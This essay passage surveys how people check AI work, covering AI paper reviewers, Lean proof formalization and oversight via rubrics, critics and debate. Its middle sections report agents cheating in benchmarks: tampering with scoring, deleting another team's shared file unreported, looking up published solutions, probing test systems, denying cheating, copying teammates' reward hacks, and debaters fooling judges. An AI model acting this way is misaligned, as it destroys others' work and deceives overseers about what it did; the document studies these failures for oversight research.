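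Some models criticize almost everything. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open-weight models whether published articles contained "clear errors". All three said most did, and Gemma 3 27B said nearly all did. These answers may often have been right, given how many mistakes the AI checker found in ordinary papers, but a reviewer that gives the same answer for every paper doesn't help anyone decide which ones to trust.

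Running a reviewer many times gives a person more possible problems to sort through. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of including a critical one. Ten runs produce about 100 problems to read. If the runs are independent, there is still a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them is critical.

Authors can put up with mistaken objections because they know their own work well enough to dismiss them quickly. Google offered its feedback tool to people submitting papers to two computer science conferences. Over 90% of those who answered a survey found the feedback mostly or very helpful, though only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other called it mostly or entirely factual. If an AI wrote the paper, there may be nobody who understands it well enough to dismiss mistaken objections that easily.

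### Mathematics checked by machine

Mathematics can avoid most of these problems because a proof checker verifies every step. Reviewers then don't need to check proofs against a list of common errors or search for unknown ones.

The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists every finite simple group. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. The result, released on October 26, 2026, has about 43.1 million lines.

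The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom calls 34 of them noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) explains that the Lean version proves the theorem in a different way.

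These errors could also make a better benchmark for AI reviewers. They occurred naturally, in work that experts relied on for decades. Because Lean rejects any argument with a gap, the list of them should include nearly every gap that affected the steps Axiom formalized. Axiom plans to release the list. Researchers could then give an AI reviewer the original articles and count how many of the errors it finds, as long as the model hasn't already seen the list.

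The remaining risk is that the checker has verified the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for any natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. But natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, though no proof of it could pass.

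An expert can easily see that mistake, but the statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and Xena reports no known claim that anyone has checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, because a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But a mistake could also make the theorem too easy to prove. If the definition of a simple group accidentally excluded every group, then "every simple group is on the list" would be trivially true.

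The checked statement can also be correct but weaker than what the paper claims. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did. People still have to compare the Lean statement with the paper's claim, which is usually far less work than checking the proof.

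### Cheating in 25 scenarios

An AI agent that works for hours can produce a good result in an unacceptable way, so an overseer has to examine what it did as well as the result. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It runs each of 20 models through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon is at 8.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest, at 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

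Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

A fixed set of scenarios has many of the strengths of a catalog. Every model faces the same situations, and Gray Swan keeps them private so that developers can't train on them. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is much too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences could be chance, since Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% has a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

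But the scenarios can't measure how often an agent would cheat on other tasks or in ways the scenarios don't allow. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A cheating rate therefore depends on both the model and the tasks, much as an analyzer's detection rate depends on the benchmark.

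How much cheating an audit finds also depends on how closely the auditor looks. For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited the record of every attempt. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating, such as finding the published solution online. Two earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of all records and 3.4% of successful ones. Those audits covered different models and conditions, so closer auditing may explain only part of the gap.

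Kouremetis then gave the models a list of forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. By a slightly different measure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test system itself, and four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions. The list helped, but an overseer who watched only for web searches would have overestimated its effect.

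*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in tasks so that a program, rather than a human or AI judge, can detect whenever an agent cheats by taking one. Researchers can also use it to test whether warning an agent about some shortcuts stops it from taking others. But planted shortcuts, like planted errors in papers, may not resemble the ones that occur naturally.

Cheating is only part of what can go wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI classifier labeled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users are less likely to notice a well-hidden cheat than a deleted folder, so the true proportions may be quite different.

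Tests of single agents would miss cheating that spreads from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's attempt, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An overseer who catches a cheat should therefore also keep other agents from seeing it.

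### Rubrics, critics and debate

Rubric grading is the equivalent of a catalog check for work that has no catalog. For the free-shipping analysis, a grader might use a rubric to check whether the report gives the number of orders, compares them with an earlier period and calculates the change correctly. This kind of grading takes little effort, is consistent and can catch omissions. But the analysis would lose points only for the wrong percentage. Adding "considers other explanations" to the rubric would help only if the grader then thought about what those explanations were, which is already an open-ended search.

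An AI critic does an open-ended search, looking for anything wrong with the work and reporting it to a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposing answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that the judge can follow an argument about a flaw they would not have found alone.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge experimental design. They took experiments from well-regarded machine learning papers and planted one flaw in a copy of each, typically changing about 2% of the text. A comparable pair for a web shop might offer free shipping to random customers in one version and only to loyal customers, who would have bought more anyway, in the other. The model had to choose the sounder version and got credit only if it chose correctly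 with the versions shown in either order.

On 1,858 such pairs, the best models succeeded about 78% to 79% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers had already removed pairs that were too easy. Models often noticed the planted flaw but excused it, for instance because the proposal disclosed it or the design was common practice. A rubric that gives points for detail and disclosure could make models excuse flaws more often.

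Reviewers rarely get a sound version to compare with. When the models scored each proposal separately, the best model scored the original above the flawed version only 68.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even with rubrics written for each item, the models did worse than when they compared the two versions side by side. On a harder subset of pairs, telling the models that one version had a flaw helped, and naming the flaw's category helped even more. But as in Anthropic's tests with hints about invariants, the researchers knew the flaw in advance, which an overseer doesn't.

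The results for debate depend on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) finds that debate helped human judges but in most settings made no comparable difference to weaker AI judges. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favorable to debate. It also cites tests in which debate worked better than three other methods, but all four became less reliable as the AI under oversight grew stronger.

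Training the debaters also risks teaching them to fool the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that models learn to point out mistakes, or to exploit a judge's blind spots, much more easily than they learn to convince the judge of the correct solution. The paper's results are generally positive, but it predicts that debaters will learn to fool the judge unless something restricts them.

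### When nobody can run a test

Critics sometimes invent flaws. In software, asking the critic to demonstrate the flaw exposes most of these inventions. For example, an AI that claims the shop refunds customers twice can show the two payments. A critic of the free-shipping analysis has no such demonstration and can say only that December probably explains the increase. The shop could test this by offering free shipping to a random half of its customers next December, but that would take a year and cost money.

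Experts may not agree that something is a flaw even when they are told what the flaw is supposed to be. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 pairs, then showed them which version had the planted flaw and what it was meant to be. The reviewers didn't accept 44 of the flaws as valid. In most of those cases, they agreed that the change affected the method but not that it clearly made the experiment worse. The sample contained many difficult pairs, and the researchers estimate that 86% of the full set is valid. Some of the models' apparent mistakes were therefore probably reasonable disagreements.

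The best approach is to find a part of the claim that someone can check. The counterexample Google's tool constructed is as good as a working attack, because a mathematician can verify it without trusting the tool. A critic that objects to a statistic can supply the recalculation, and one that objects to a citation can quote the source. The shop's orders from the last three Decembers would be a weaker test than an experiment, but the shop already has them.

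If no such test exists, an overseer can at least check whether the judge gives the same verdict when the order of a pair is swapped. In the *Tampered ML* study, Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time. It was right in both orders for only 43% of the pairs, in just one order for 46%, and in neither for 11%. When its two verdicts agreed, it was therefore right about 80% of the time (43 out of 54), but accepting only those verdicts leaves almost half of the pairs undecided. Agreement between different models is weaker evidence than it seems if they share preferences, such as one for conventional designs.

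An overseer can also reject an analysis without proving its conclusion false. The shop can see that comparing November with December can't show whether free shipping increased sales, even if it doesn't know whether it did. This makes criticism easier, perhaps too easy, because a critic can call the evidence in almost any study insufficient. To be useful, the critic has to name a specific alternative explanation and say what evidence would distinguish it from the original one. The Ethereum Foundation asks much the same of its agents. For a paper or an analysis, the shop may then have to decide whether that evidence is worth collecting.
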